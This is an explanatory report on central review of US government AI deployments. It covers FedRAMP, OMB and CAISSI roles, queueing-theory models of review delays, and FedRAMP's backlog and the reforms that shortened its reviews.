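# Central Review of Government AI Deployments: Delays, Expertise and Alternatives

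## What is central review of AI deployments, and who carries it out?

In central review, one office examines a product, rule or use on behalf of a whole government before it may go ahead. Governments use it when many departments face the same technical question and few employ people who can answer it. In the United States, a White House office has reviewed regulations since 1981, and one federal programme has checked the security of commercial cloud services since 2011. But no single American office approves the AI systems that departments use. An official who wants to use such a system needs several approvals, some central and some local, each covering a different question.

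Suppose a department that pays housing and disability benefits wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers. The assistant is a commercial large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write text in reply, and it runs on the vendor's cloud servers. Caseworkers would at first use it to look up the department's rules and summarise long case files, and later to ask whether a claimant still qualifies. The department is the adopter, the body that wants to use the system.

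### The approvals the assistant meets

Claimants' files would leave the department's own computers, so the vendor's cloud service needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. The vendor documents its security and usually hires a third-party assessor, an accredited private firm, to check its claims. Government staff then decide whether the service passes, and FedRAMP (2026) describes itself as the final assessor. Services that pass go on a public list from which any department may choose. If the department built the assistant itself, only for its own use, the assistant would fall outside FedRAMP's scope, but any rented cloud infrastructure it ran on would still be covered.

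Before the department can switch the assistant on, a senior official, called the authorizing official, must sign an authorization to operate (ATO), which accepts the risk of running the system. This requirement follows from federal information-security law, which covers every system a department runs, in the cloud or elsewhere, as CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid, explains to its staff. Rules that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June require the signature even when FedRAMP has already approved the cloud service. The official must presume that FedRAMP's security assessment is adequate, and may demand more evidence from the vendor only if the head of the department or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. That leaves the department's own side of the system to review, such as its security settings and the files the assistant may open.

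Neither approval settles whether the assistant gives caseworkers correct answers. The department must judge that under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people or critical services. An assistant that finds the right page of a manual probably isn't high-impact. OMB presumes that an assistant advising on continued eligibility for a benefit is, which makes it harder to exempt. For high-impact uses, the department must test the assistant, assess its likely effects, have an uninvolved colleague review that assessment, and get a signature, separate from the ATO, from an official who accepts the risk.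 The department's chief AI officer runs the process, and OMB receives reports but does not approve each use.

Much depends on how officials classify a use. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

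The purchase brings further conditions. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to change their procurement policies so that contracts for language models require compliance with those principles. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that GSA had added AI-specific contract language with a starting date of 19 October. Of the decisions about whether the assistant may run, only FedRAMP's is central review, and the department's own officials make the others.

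### FedRAMP, OIRA and CAISSI

FedRAMP began with a memorandum from the federal chief information officer in December 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Its staff examine information security, meaning whether a vendor's safeguards keep data confidential, intact and available. They read documents and may also commission a "red team", experts who attack the service as an intruder would. They do not test whether a model's answers are accurate, fair or safe. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) states that an authorization "is not an endorsement of a product or service". When FedRAMP (2025) began to give priority to conversational AI services, its criteria included access controls, demand from at least five large agencies and the separation of customers' data, but none concerned the quality of the answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise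 was the first service on the priority list. Many people inside and outside government nevertheless mistook a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk, which FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* gives as the reason for renaming it "certification".

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is part of OMB. Congress created it in 1980 to oversee federal paperwork, and a year later President Reagan had it review the substance of agencies' regulations before publication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* recounts. Agencies send OIRA their significant draft rules, and its staff consult other departments, compare each draft with the president's policy and try to settle conflicts. In 2025 the requirement expanded to the historically independent regulators, under what OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025)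 calls "centralized regulatory review". OIRA reviews rules, not technology, so it would never review the caseworkers' assistant itself. The department would deal with OIRA only in limited cases, for instance if it issued a significant regulation on the use of AI in eligibility decisions.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and took its current full name in 2026. Its staff test AI models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center's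 duties and lists no power to approve or refuse a product.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate, voluntary arrangement. If a classified test of a new model's cyber abilities marks it as a covered frontier model, the developer may choose to give the government access 30 days before other trusted partners. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the National Security Agency as the lead for that test and notes that the order does not require licensing. The department could buy its assistant even if no one in government had examined the underlying model.

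Even after a thorough evaluation of that model, the department would still have to evaluate its deployment. Model evaluation tests the trained system by itself, for what it can do and what harm it could assist, whereas deployment evaluation tests it where it is used, with the department's rulebook and files, caseworkers who are short of time, and claimants whose payments depend on the result. A model that reliably refuses to help with a nerve agent may still misread the income limit for a housing benefit, and one with mediocre scores in mathematics may summarise letters well.

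OMB's rules for high-impact AI call for evaluation of the deployment, with tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes". If the vendor does not share its code and model, the department must query the service and examine its outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Central experts can help with evaluation methods. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA measure how AI performs in agencies' everyday work on USAi, a shared platform where federal staff try out models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the planned products include guidelines for assessment before deployment and tools agencies can use to measure performance afterwards.

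This difference limits what one office can do for all departments. One evaluation of a model serves every department that uses it, but an evaluation of the caseworkers' assistant serves one department, perhaps only one of its benefit programmes. The work therefore grows with the number of uses.

### What the older records can show about AI

FedRAMP and OIRA have reviewed cases for many years, whereas early government access to frontier models under Executive Order 14409 dates only from 2026. FedRAMP is the closer comparison because its staff judge commercial technology that vendors keep changing, for departments that are waiting to use it, and AI services already go through its procedures. Its record can show how long such an office takes and what happens when it changes its methods, but it is a poor guide to how long judging accuracy or harm would take. FedRAMP reviewers compare a service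 with a common baseline of security controls, while OMB prescribes no equivalent baseline of accuracy for a benefits assistant, and each department must develop its own tests.

OIRA's record is longer and easier to consult, because its *Regulatory Review Disclosure* page offers a daily list of rules under review and statistics back to 1981. The record is good evidence of how a central office handles a steady flow of cases under a nominal deadline, but weak evidence about technical difficulty, because a rule may wait for political reasons. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014) found rules that had been with OIRA for more than two years and interpreted the delays as signs of conflict with presidential policy. Hiring more engineers would not have shortened those delays. A draft rule also stays the same during review unless the government rewrites it, whereas a vendor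 may replace an AI model at any time.

OIRA reports the length of a review only when the review ends, so the average review time can look short while old cases pile up, then rise when staff clear them. Any AI reviewer that published times only for its finished cases would mislead readers in the same way.

### The case for one office

A central office lets departments share scarce experts. Few people can test a language model for dangerous abilities or find the weak points in a cloud service, and a small agency may employ none of them. The government can pool these experts without putting them all in one place. The TRAINS taskforce on testing AI for national security began with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and NIST reports that it had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026.

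A single office also applies a single standard, so vendors do not face different requirements at each agency, and claimants' data get the same protection whichever agency holds them. But a common standard suits some departments badly, so OMB lets an agency ask for more security than FedRAMP requires if it can justify the need.

The saving for vendors is the best-documented advantage. According to OMB, agencies had reused existing FedRAMP authorizations hundreds of times by July 2024, across more than 300 offerings. Without reuse, many of those cases would have required another full assessment of the same service. The saving extends only to what departments have in common, such as the assistant's servers, and not to how accurately it handles one department's benefit rules.

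A central reviewer also has no stake in an agency's launch. Officials who have promised faster decisions on claims have a motive to overlook the assistant's mistakes, and under OMB's rules the reviewer of a high-impact use works in the same agency and need only have stayed out of the development. Independence from the vendor matters just as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors whom the companies choose. Centralising review does not solve this by itself. FedRAMP also relies on assessors whom the vendor selects and pays, although government staff check their work. Central reviewers are not necessarily independent of politics either. OIRA, for example, is part of the president's own office.

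### When review scales

These advantages matter little if the office cannot handle its workload. Central review scales if it still passes three tests as the number of AI systems grows.

The office's throughput, the number of cases it decides in a given period, must keep pace with submissions. If ten services arrive every month and the office decides eight, the backlog grows by 24 cases in a year, even if every reviewer works quickly.

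The decision must also arrive while the version under review is still current. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later, according to NIST. A department that waited a year for a decision on its assistant could easily receive one about a model the vendor no longer offered. Minor updates need not trigger a new review. OMB reserves the term "significant modification" for changes that alter an AI system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, which is a sensible threshold for reviewing a system again. FedRAMP monitors how a vendor manages its updates without approving each one in advance. This works better for security than for accuracy, since a new model behind the same safeguards may give caseworkers different answers about who qualifies. The time that matters to the department is the end-to-end time, from its decision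 to seek approval until caseworkers can use the assistant. The final review time, which a complete application spends with the central office, is only part of it.

The review must still catch serious faults, because an office can clear its backlog and decide promptly by checking less. For the assistant, a serious fault would be one that exposed case files or led caseworkers to cut off people who qualify. This test is the hardest to apply, because missed faults may come to light only after they do harm, and a low count of faults can mean either good products or careless reviewing. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that the abilities of AI systems are growing rapidly but the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools to close the gap. If that diagnosis is right, an office with the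 same staff and methods would miss more faults each year, even with no queue.

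## Why do review queues grow?

Long queues form at offices that receive more cases than they can decide. They also form at offices with enough staff for a whole year's cases, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that studies waiting lines, has simple formulas for both situations, which require only a few figures about an office, such as how many cases it receives and how many it can decide.

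### Backlog divided by throughput

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little proved that the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. When a backlog is roughly steady, cases leave as fast as they arrive, so the arrival rate equals the throughput. For a review office, Little's law then becomes:

average wait = backlog ÷ throughput

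FedRAMP began fiscal year 2025 with nearly 90 cloud services in its backlog and planned to complete only 50 authorizations that year (FedRAMP, 2025). At that pace, a service joining the back of the queue could expect to wait about 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8 years. FedRAMP reported similar waits of more than a year, and at times almost two.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) traces the law to the physical fact that an item in a queue is also accumulating waiting time. A backlog that stays at 90 cases for a year accumulates 90 × 365 = 32,850 days of waiting. If 50 cases pass through in that year, the wait averages 657 days per case, or 1.8 years.

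The law also fits FedRAMP's much shorter queue by July 2025. FedRAMP (2025) reported more than 100 authorizations in six months and an average queue of under 15 services. At that pace, a service joining a queue of 15 would wait about 27 days, which is consistent with the typical review time of under five weeks that FedRAMP reported.

Little's proof does not require steady arrivals or any particular order of service, but his law describes a past period and cannot forecast the next one. The estimate of 1.8 years assumed that FedRAMP would decide 50 cases a year, but FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog and completed 131 authorizations by its traditional route that year. At that rate, a backlog of 90 would take about eight months to clear.

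The result also depends on which cases the office counts. FedRAMP now aims to finish a review in 30 days, not counting time spent waiting for the vendor. If the backlog excludes cases sent back to vendors, Little's law gives only the final review time, not the end-to-end time.

In November 2026, Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that nearly 100 products had begun certification under 20x, FedRAMP's newer and more automated process. Some of those vendors were probably still preparing their evidence. To certify all the products within a year, FedRAMP would need to average about eight a month. In the first three months after it opened the process to all vendors, it certified eight in total, seven at the entry level. The rate would have to rise about threefold, although the early rate is a poor guide to the later one because new processes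 usually start slowly.

### Why an office needs spare capacity

Little's law gives the wait once the backlog is known. Another formula predicts how large the backlog will become. It describes the simplest office, where a single reviewer takes cases one at a time in the order they arrive. If capacity is the number of cases the reviewer could decide in a year without ever being idle, then:

average time from submission to decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

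A reviewer who can handle 50 cases a year takes 7.3 days to review an average case. If 45 cases arrive each year, the average time from submission to decision is 1 ÷ (50 − 45) = 0.2 years, or 73 days. The average case spends 7.3 of those days in review and the rest in the queue.

| Cases arriving a year | Reviewer's time in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases in the office |
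|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 15 days | 1 |
| 40 | 80% | 37 days | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 73 days | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 183 days | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 year | 49 |
| 55 | more than 100% | no limit | grows by about 5 a year |

When arrivals rise from 45 to 49 a year, the workload grows by 9% but the average time grows fivefold. This happens because capacity that a reviewer leaves unused in a quiet month can't be used later. When a cluster of cases arrives, the reviewer can work it off only with the capacity left over from the normal flow. With 45 arrivals a year that surplus is five cases, so ten extra cases take about two years to clear, while with 49 arrivals it is one case and clearing them takes a decade.

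If a reviewer were idle one day in ten and a manager filled that time with more cases because the office seemed overstaffed, applicants would wait months longer.

At 55 arrivals a year, there is no stable average wait because the backlog grows by about five cases a year. The reviewer needs 7.3 days for each case, so each year's applicants wait about 36 days longer than the previous year's. The problem may be hard to see at first, since waits in the first year are no worse than those at an office that is merely busy.

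The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, so a new one is equally likely on any day, whatever happened the day before. It also assumes that no applicant gives up and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few that last several times the average. The results are long-run averages. An office that opened with an empty queue would take years to reach 73 days at 45 arrivals, and far longer to reach a year at 49. The steep rise in delays near full capacity is therefore a better guide than any single figure in the table.

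Applications arrive roughly at random when vendors apply independently, but FedRAMP often sets the opening dates, which can bring many in at once. FedRAMP (2026) announced that it would accept entry-level 20x applications from 3 August 2026 and applications for the next two levels from 31 August. In July, after it opened a window for new listings, it received nearly 30 forms in less than 30 days. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that an earlier pilot received 26 complete packages between 30 May and 18 August 2025, and that reviewers finished 13 of them during that phase. FedRAMP blamed unexpected demand, and a government shutdown that began on 1 October made the delay worse.

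Such clusters lengthen the queue even if the yearly total stays the same. The mathematician John Kingman derived an approximation for this effect in 1961. If 45 cases still arrive each year, but the gaps between them vary twice as much as under random arrival, his approximation gives an average wait before review of about 164 days instead of 66.

### A few very large cases

Uneven review times have a similar effect, which Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchin worked out in the early 1930s. Their result follows from Little's law in two steps. A new case first waits for the review in progress to finish. If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, and the current review has on average *R* days left when a new case arrives, this costs *u* × *R* days. The new case then waits for every case already in line. By Little's law, the number in line equals the arrival rate times the average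 wait *W*, so clearing the line takes *u* × *W* days. Setting *W* = *u* × *R* + *u* × *W* and solving gives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

*W* = *R* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

*R* equals the average of the squared review times divided by twice the average review time. Squaring gives long reviews far more weight than short ones.

Waits grow when review times vary more, even if the average review takes no longer. Suppose the same reviewer receives 45 cases a year and spends an average of 7.3 days on each. If every review took exactly 7.3 days, a case arriving during a review would wait an average of 3.65 days for that review to finish, and the average wait, including the queue, would be 3.65 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 33 days. Now suppose that in every 50 cases, 45 take 3 days each and five take 46 days each. The average review time and the reviewer's workload are unchanged, but *R*, the average time left on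 the current review, rises to 15 days. The average wait rises to 135 days, about four times as long, even for cases that need only three days of review.

The five large cases have this effect because they take up 230 of the 365 days of review that the 50 cases require. If a new case arrives while the reviewer is busy, there is a 63% chance that the reviewer is working on one of these five.

AI is likely to produce a mix of small and large reviews. Checking an assistant that finds pages in a manual is a small job. A system that advises on who keeps a benefit needs tests that the reviewer may first have to design, and the first few reviews of any new type of system will take longest. Better paperwork can shorten both small and large reviews. In its account of a second 20x pilot, FedRAMP listed practices that had significantly shortened reviews, including machine-readable submissions in a consistent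 format and clear definitions of when a security check counts as failed.

### One queue or ten

If uneven arrivals and uneven cases cause much of the waiting, departments can reduce it by sharing reviewers. Suppose ten departments each have one reviewer, who can decide one case a month and receives 0.8 cases a month. By the single-reviewer formula, a case takes an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 months, including four months in the queue and one under review.

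Now put the ten reviewers in one office with one queue, where the next free reviewer takes the case at the front. The office receives 8 cases a month and can decide 10. The chance that a new case finds all the reviewers busy comes from the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges. With *n* reviewers and *a* reviewer-months of work arriving each month:

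chance of waiting = *X* ÷ (*S* + *X*)

Here *X* = (*aⁿ* ÷ *n*!) × *n* ÷ (*n* − *a*), and *S* is the sum of *aᵏ* ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1. With *n* = 10 and *a* = 8, *X* is about 1,479 and *S* about 2,136, so the chance of waiting is 41%. Cases that wait spend an average of 1 ÷ (10 − 8) = 0.5 months in the queue, which is 0.2 months averaged over all cases. With the month of review, the average case takes 1.2 months, compared with five months in the separate departments.

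The separate departments and the shared office have the same staff, cases and hours of work, and each reviewer is idle a fifth of the time. With separate departments, a reviewer in one can be idle while cases wait in another, which can't happen in the shared office. Larger teams can therefore safely run closer to full capacity, and *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems* quantifies this economy of scale.

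This calculation assumes that all ten reviewers are equally quick with every department's cases. Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) note that the standard proof in favour of pooling depends on identical servers and on customers with similar needs. Reviewers of AI deployments may not meet that condition. Someone who has worked in the housing department for years knows its benefit rules, whereas a central reviewer has to learn them before judging whether an assistant applies them correctly. The gain shrinks quickly as central reviewers slow down:

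| Cases each central reviewer can decide a month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (as fast as a departmental reviewer) | 1.2 months |
| 0.90 | 1.7 months |
| 0.85 | 2.8 months |
| 0.82 | 5.8 months |
| 0.80 | no limit |

A central office whose reviewers are 10% slower still has much shorter delays than the departments. Delays are equal when the central reviewers decide a little under 18% fewer cases than departmental reviewers. At 20% fewer, the ten reviewers can decide only eight cases a month, exactly as many as arrive, and the backlog grows without limit. The margin is narrow because the departments in this example were already using 80% of their reviewers' time. If their reviewers had been less busy, the central office could have been slower still before its backlog grew without limit, but the departments would also have had shorter queues to begin with.

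Pooling can also slow down people who know the work equally well. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) analysed 231,081 patient records from an emergency department in northern California. Until August 2008, patients waited in a common queue, and a physician took responsibility for them only once they had a bed. Then staff began assigning each patient in the main part of the department to a physician on arrival. Stays became 10% shorter, or 32 minutes for an average patient of medium severity. The journal version compared the change with a control group and found stays 17% shorter and waits 9% shorter.

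Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to physicians being able to see which waiting patients were theirs and having a reason to free up beds for them. In a common queue, a physician who finishes early simply gets another patient. A reviewer in a central office may have the same weak incentive, in addition to knowing the department less well. But the study covered only one hospital, and a 10% longer stay does not mean that physicians treated 10% fewer patients, so these percentages cannot be compared directly with the 18%.

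Faster decisions may also attract more applicants. Most of the theory assumes that customers join a queue however long it is. When Sunar and colleagues let customers see the queue before deciding whether to join, pooling sometimes made the average time longer, because fewer customers decline to join a common queue and it stays fuller. In the example above, adopters who would never have applied for a five-month review might apply for one that takes five weeks. If they raised arrivals from 8 to about 9.8 cases a month, the average time would return to five months, although the office would have the benefit of deciding more cases.

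Departments can get part of the benefit of a central queue while keeping separate ones. *To Pool or Not to Pool* examines separate queues in which each new customer joins the shortest one. In large systems, this can do better than a common queue at serving customers within a target time. To use it for government reviews, departments would have to accept one another's decisions, and reviewers would have to handle some unfamiliar cases.

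### What a priority lane does

An office that cannot shorten its review queue can still change the order, as FedRAMP did for conversational AI services. Vendors of these services could apply outside the normal submission window and got extra help before and after the review.

A priority lane for AI products shortens their reviews but makes other services wait longer. Suppose the single reviewer with capacity for 50 cases a year receives 15 AI products and 30 other services each year, with the same spread of review times. Without a lane, both groups take 73 days on average. If the reviewer always takes a waiting AI product next, without interrupting a review already in progress, AI products take about 17 days on average and the others about 101. The average across all 45 cases is still 73 days, because the reviewer does the same work in a different order.

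The lane also becomes less useful as more products qualify. If 30 of the 45 cases are AI products, they take about 24 days and the other 15 services take about 172 days. A government may accept this if delaying an AI service does more harm than delaying a payroll system, for example, but the payroll system's extra wait is still a drawback of the AI policy.

Giving priority to quick cases can shorten the average wait. In the earlier example, with 3-day and 46-day reviews, the average wait before review was 135 days. If the reviewer takes the short cases first, those cases wait about 20 days and the long ones about 203. The average falls to 39 days because each short case delays the others very little. A lane for AI products would reduce the average in this way only if they were quicker to review than everything else.

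FedRAMP's priority lane also used a quicker process, because vendors had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. Giving those vendors extra help still took staff time, and FedRAMP began its next fiscal year in October 2025 with nearly ten full-time posts unfilled.

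## How long did FedRAMP authorization take, and what shortened it?

In October 2024, a vendor that already had an agency sponsor for its cloud service could expect FedRAMP authorization to take two to three years, including one to two years of final review by FedRAMP's own staff. By September 2025, FedRAMP had cleared its backlog and reported that final reviews took under 30 days. That year's reforms did much less to shorten the earlier steps of the traditional route, which FedRAMP is now replacing with 20x.

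### The traditional route

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a detailed outside account of the traditional route in *Cloud Security* (2024). It sent questionnaires to six major agencies and 13 vendors, and 11 of the vendors replied. GAO warns that their experience may not apply to others, but the answers show where cases got stuck.

A vendor first had to find a sponsor, the first agency to authorize its service. The sponsor did most of the government's work and later agencies could reuse it, so an agency that could wait had a reason to let another go first. Four vendors told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted the services but did not want to pay for the staff or contractors that sponsoring required. Five of the six agencies said they lacked the money, staff or time.

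The vendor then wrote a security plan describing the service and its safeguards, and hired a third-party assessor. The assessor drew up a test plan with the sponsor's input, tested the service and reported its weaknesses, and the vendor set out how it would deal with them. Many vendors had to rebuild part of their service to pass. Eight told GAO that meeting the federal requirements was slow and expensive, and several of them said this was because they had designed their services for commercial customers. Two had to change how they encrypted data.

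Next, the sponsor reviewed the documents, sent questions back, weighed the remaining risk and signed an ATO. Either the sponsor or the vendor could delay the review. Officials at Veterans Affairs said vendors answered slowly, while one vendor complained that agencies had no formal procedure for the review. Another vendor blamed turnover among authorizing officials, because each new one had to learn the case.

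The file reached FedRAMP for final review only after the sponsor had signed its ATO. FedRAMP staff read the test plan and the assessor's report, asked the vendor for corrections and put the service on the public list. Officials at CMS told GAO that FedRAMP did not do these reviews promptly. Because the sponsor could already use the service, the delay mainly affected other agencies waiting for the listing and the vendor hoping to sell to them.

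After authorization, the vendor had to keep reporting on security weaknesses and ask permission before it made a significant change to the service.

Some vendors could avoid the search for a sponsor by going through the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of Defense, Homeland Security and GSA. The board chose services by criteria such as how many agencies already used them, reviewed them and issued provisional ATOs. This route was not necessarily quicker. One vendor told GAO that for several months after it submitted its package, the board did not answer its requests for updates.

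Sponsoring a service was expensive, though the exact cost is unknown. Five agencies gave GAO estimates for 59 services they sponsored between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all the estimates were between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, but a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 for each of 27 services, or roughly $10 million in total. Eight vendors reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million.

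Some of this spread comes from counting different costs. One vendor's figure of $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also covered its own labour, contractors and infrastructure changes. OMB had not told agencies which costs to count, and GAO concluded that without consistent data OMB could not tell whether FedRAMP was saving money, which was one of the reasons for creating the program.

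Most of the timings come from FedRAMP and from companies with an interest in the process, because GAO asked about costs and obstacles rather than durations. The assessor Lazarus Alliance's *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* gives a median of 42 business days, or about two months, from the start of an assessment to the draft report, based on 12 of the firm's own cases. The compliance company Ignyte says approval of changes to an already authorized service takes three to four months. In 2023, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that FedRAMP quotes, said such approval took four to 12 months.

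| Step | Who held the file | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | Vendor | No limit |
| Third-party assessment | Assessor and vendor | About two months for the assessment itself |
| Agency authorization | Sponsor | About a year, including the assessment and the vendor's preparation |
| Final review | FedRAMP | One to two years |
| Approval of each significant change | Agency security teams | Three to 12 months |

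FedRAMP authorization took two to three years in all, including one to two years of final review, which leaves about a year for the earlier steps. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the central office held the file for at least half of the time. In December 2023, before the backlog peaked, the Business Software Alliance gave a shorter total of 12 to 18 months for the review of a new product.

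### How the backlog built up

FedRAMP authorized a little more than 350 services in its first 13 years. In the five years to 2024 it averaged fewer than 50 a year, and a GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that the total for fiscal year 2024 was 49. Vendors were applying faster than that. They submitted 67 traditional packages in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, according to FedRAMP. By July 2024 more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for final review, and by October the backlog was close to 90.

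By then, the Joint Authorization Board had not operated for nearly a year. Congress had created the FedRAMP Board to replace it in December 2022, but FedRAMP still had to build a new route for vendors without a sponsor. In September 2024, Representative Nancy Mace complained that the government had closed one route before it had an alternative, stranding vendors that had already invested in the old one. Outsiders also pressed FedRAMP to put all its resources into the few vendors that the old board had abandoned, just as its temporary extra funding ran out.

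### What cleared it

FedRAMP began moving staff onto the backlog in December 2024, when it made the backlog its top priority and postponed almost everything else. With the new board's approval, it also changed the purpose of final reviews. By FedRAMP's account, reviewers had been trying to eliminate all risk, and they now checked whether agencies had the information to make their own risk decisions.

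The new test shortens reviews because it requires less of the vendor. A reviewer who wants no remaining risk has a reason to return the file whenever the assessor's report shows a weakness, and each return adds a round of corrections. Under the new test, a service with a known weakness can pass if its documents describe the weakness clearly, and each agency's authorizing official then decides whether to accept it. The sponsor had already assessed and accepted the same risk.

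FedRAMP finished fiscal year 2025 with 131 traditional authorizations and 13 under 20x, almost three times the total for 2024. It moved staff to reviews and changed the test at the same time, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. The extra staff can explain a temporary rise in decisions, but only the change of test would keep reviews short once those staff returned to their other work.

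It is harder to tell whether the shorter reviews missed more faults, because FedRAMP's summary of the year counts submissions, authorizations and meetings but not the faults reviewers caught or missed. Files had spent a year or more at FedRAMP, probably mostly in the queue, so a much shorter wait does not by itself mean careless reviewing, though the new test narrowed what reviewers looked for.

The 2025 total also depended on clearing old cases. GSA (2025) counted 114 traditional authorizations by the end of July, but FedRAMP had received only 69 new packages since October, or about seven a month. In August and September, FedRAMP authorized 17 more. That was about eight a month, down from 11 a month earlier in the year and close to the rate at which new packages arrived.

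These counts leave about 30 cases unexplained. Nearly 90 old cases and 69 new ones make almost 160, so about 45 should have remained after 114 authorizations, but FedRAMP reported an average queue of under 15. The missing cases may have been back with vendors for corrections, or the vendors may have dropped out. If they were with vendors, those vendors and the agencies that wanted their services were still waiting, even though FedRAMP's queue was short.

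### What the "five weeks" measured

In August, Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported GSA's estimate that authorization had taken about five weeks since the launch of 20x, compared with more than a year on average in 2024. FedRAMP's July monthly report had used the figure more narrowly, giving "under five weeks" as the typical review time for services that an agency had already authorized. In June, FedRAMP had reported 30 days or less from submission to authorization. The June and July times were both measured from when FedRAMP received a finished package.

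The claim is accurate as a comparison of final review times, which fell from 1–2 years to about a month. But 20x contributed little to the improvement, because FedRAMP had moved its staff onto the backlog three months before it announced 20x, and the first four 20x authorizations came only in July 2025.

The effect on end-to-end time was smaller, and it depended on who was waiting. If the steps before final review still took about a year, a vendor with a sponsor would now need about 13 months in total, instead of the two or three years it once needed. An agency waiting for the listing would save as much time. A sponsor would save almost none, because it could use the service from the day it signed its ATO. If the benefits department had sponsored the vendor of its caseworkers' assistant, even a one-day final review would not have let the caseworkers start sooner.

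### How 20x works

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts it with the traditional route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. Rev5 requires a sponsor and depends on staff who read long documents. 20x drops the sponsor requirement, replaces the catalogue with Key Security Indicators and relies heavily on automated checks.

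A Key Security Indicator describes a result the service must achieve. Under Rev5, a vendor might write a paragraph about its policy on who can open customers' data. Under 20x, it could instead supply the output of a program that regularly checks the permissions on every account.

FedRAMP describes a Rev5 certification as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on paperwork. To earn a 20x certification, a vendor must show that it can keep validating its security so that the evidence stays current. In the first pilot, FedRAMP required vendors to keep that evidence in an online repository, along with their monitoring reports, lists of known weaknesses and notices of changes, and to let agencies request access. Third-party assessors remained part of the process, and 11 took part in the pilot.

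Removing the sponsor requirement eliminates a step with no time limit, but vendors still have to prepare. Knox Systems, a company that works with FedRAMP vendors, reports that FedRAMP learned from the first pilot that vendors' approaches varied widely and that their engineers would have to be heavily involved. Automated evidence also suits some questions better than others. A program can confirm that a vendor encrypts its files, but people have to test whether a user could trick a chatbot into revealing another claimant's file.

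### AI services first, then everyone

FedRAMP published its criteria for giving priority to AI services on 18 August 2025 and added ChatGPT to the list on 2 September. The priority depended on a second 20x pilot, which FedRAMP planned to open in October. The government shutdown delayed the pilot until 18 November, 11 weeks after ChatGPT joined the list. FedRAMP admitted only AI services with priority, vendors that had passed the first pilot, and a few kinds of tool it considered critical, such as security compliance software. FedRAMP's *Timeline* records 14 submissions and an initial eight authorizations by the end of the pilot in March 2026.

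In June 2026, FedRAMP combined its requirements into the Consolidated Rules for 2026 and opened 20x to all vendors. It had hoped to do this by the end of March but began taking applications in August. The rules use four classes in place of the old low, moderate and high impact ratings, which describe how much harm a security failure could do. Will counted the 20x certifications in each class at the start of November.

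| Class | What it replaces | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", a preliminary listing | 7 |
| B | Low impact | 12, all from the pilots |
| C | Moderate impact | 15, of which 14 from the pilots |
| D | High impact | None; pilot planned for late 2026 |

The benefits assistant would probably need Class C, because a leak of their files could seriously harm claimants. Most demand is also for Class C. GAO found that about 76% of the authorizations in use at the 24 largest agencies in 2023 were for services rated moderate.

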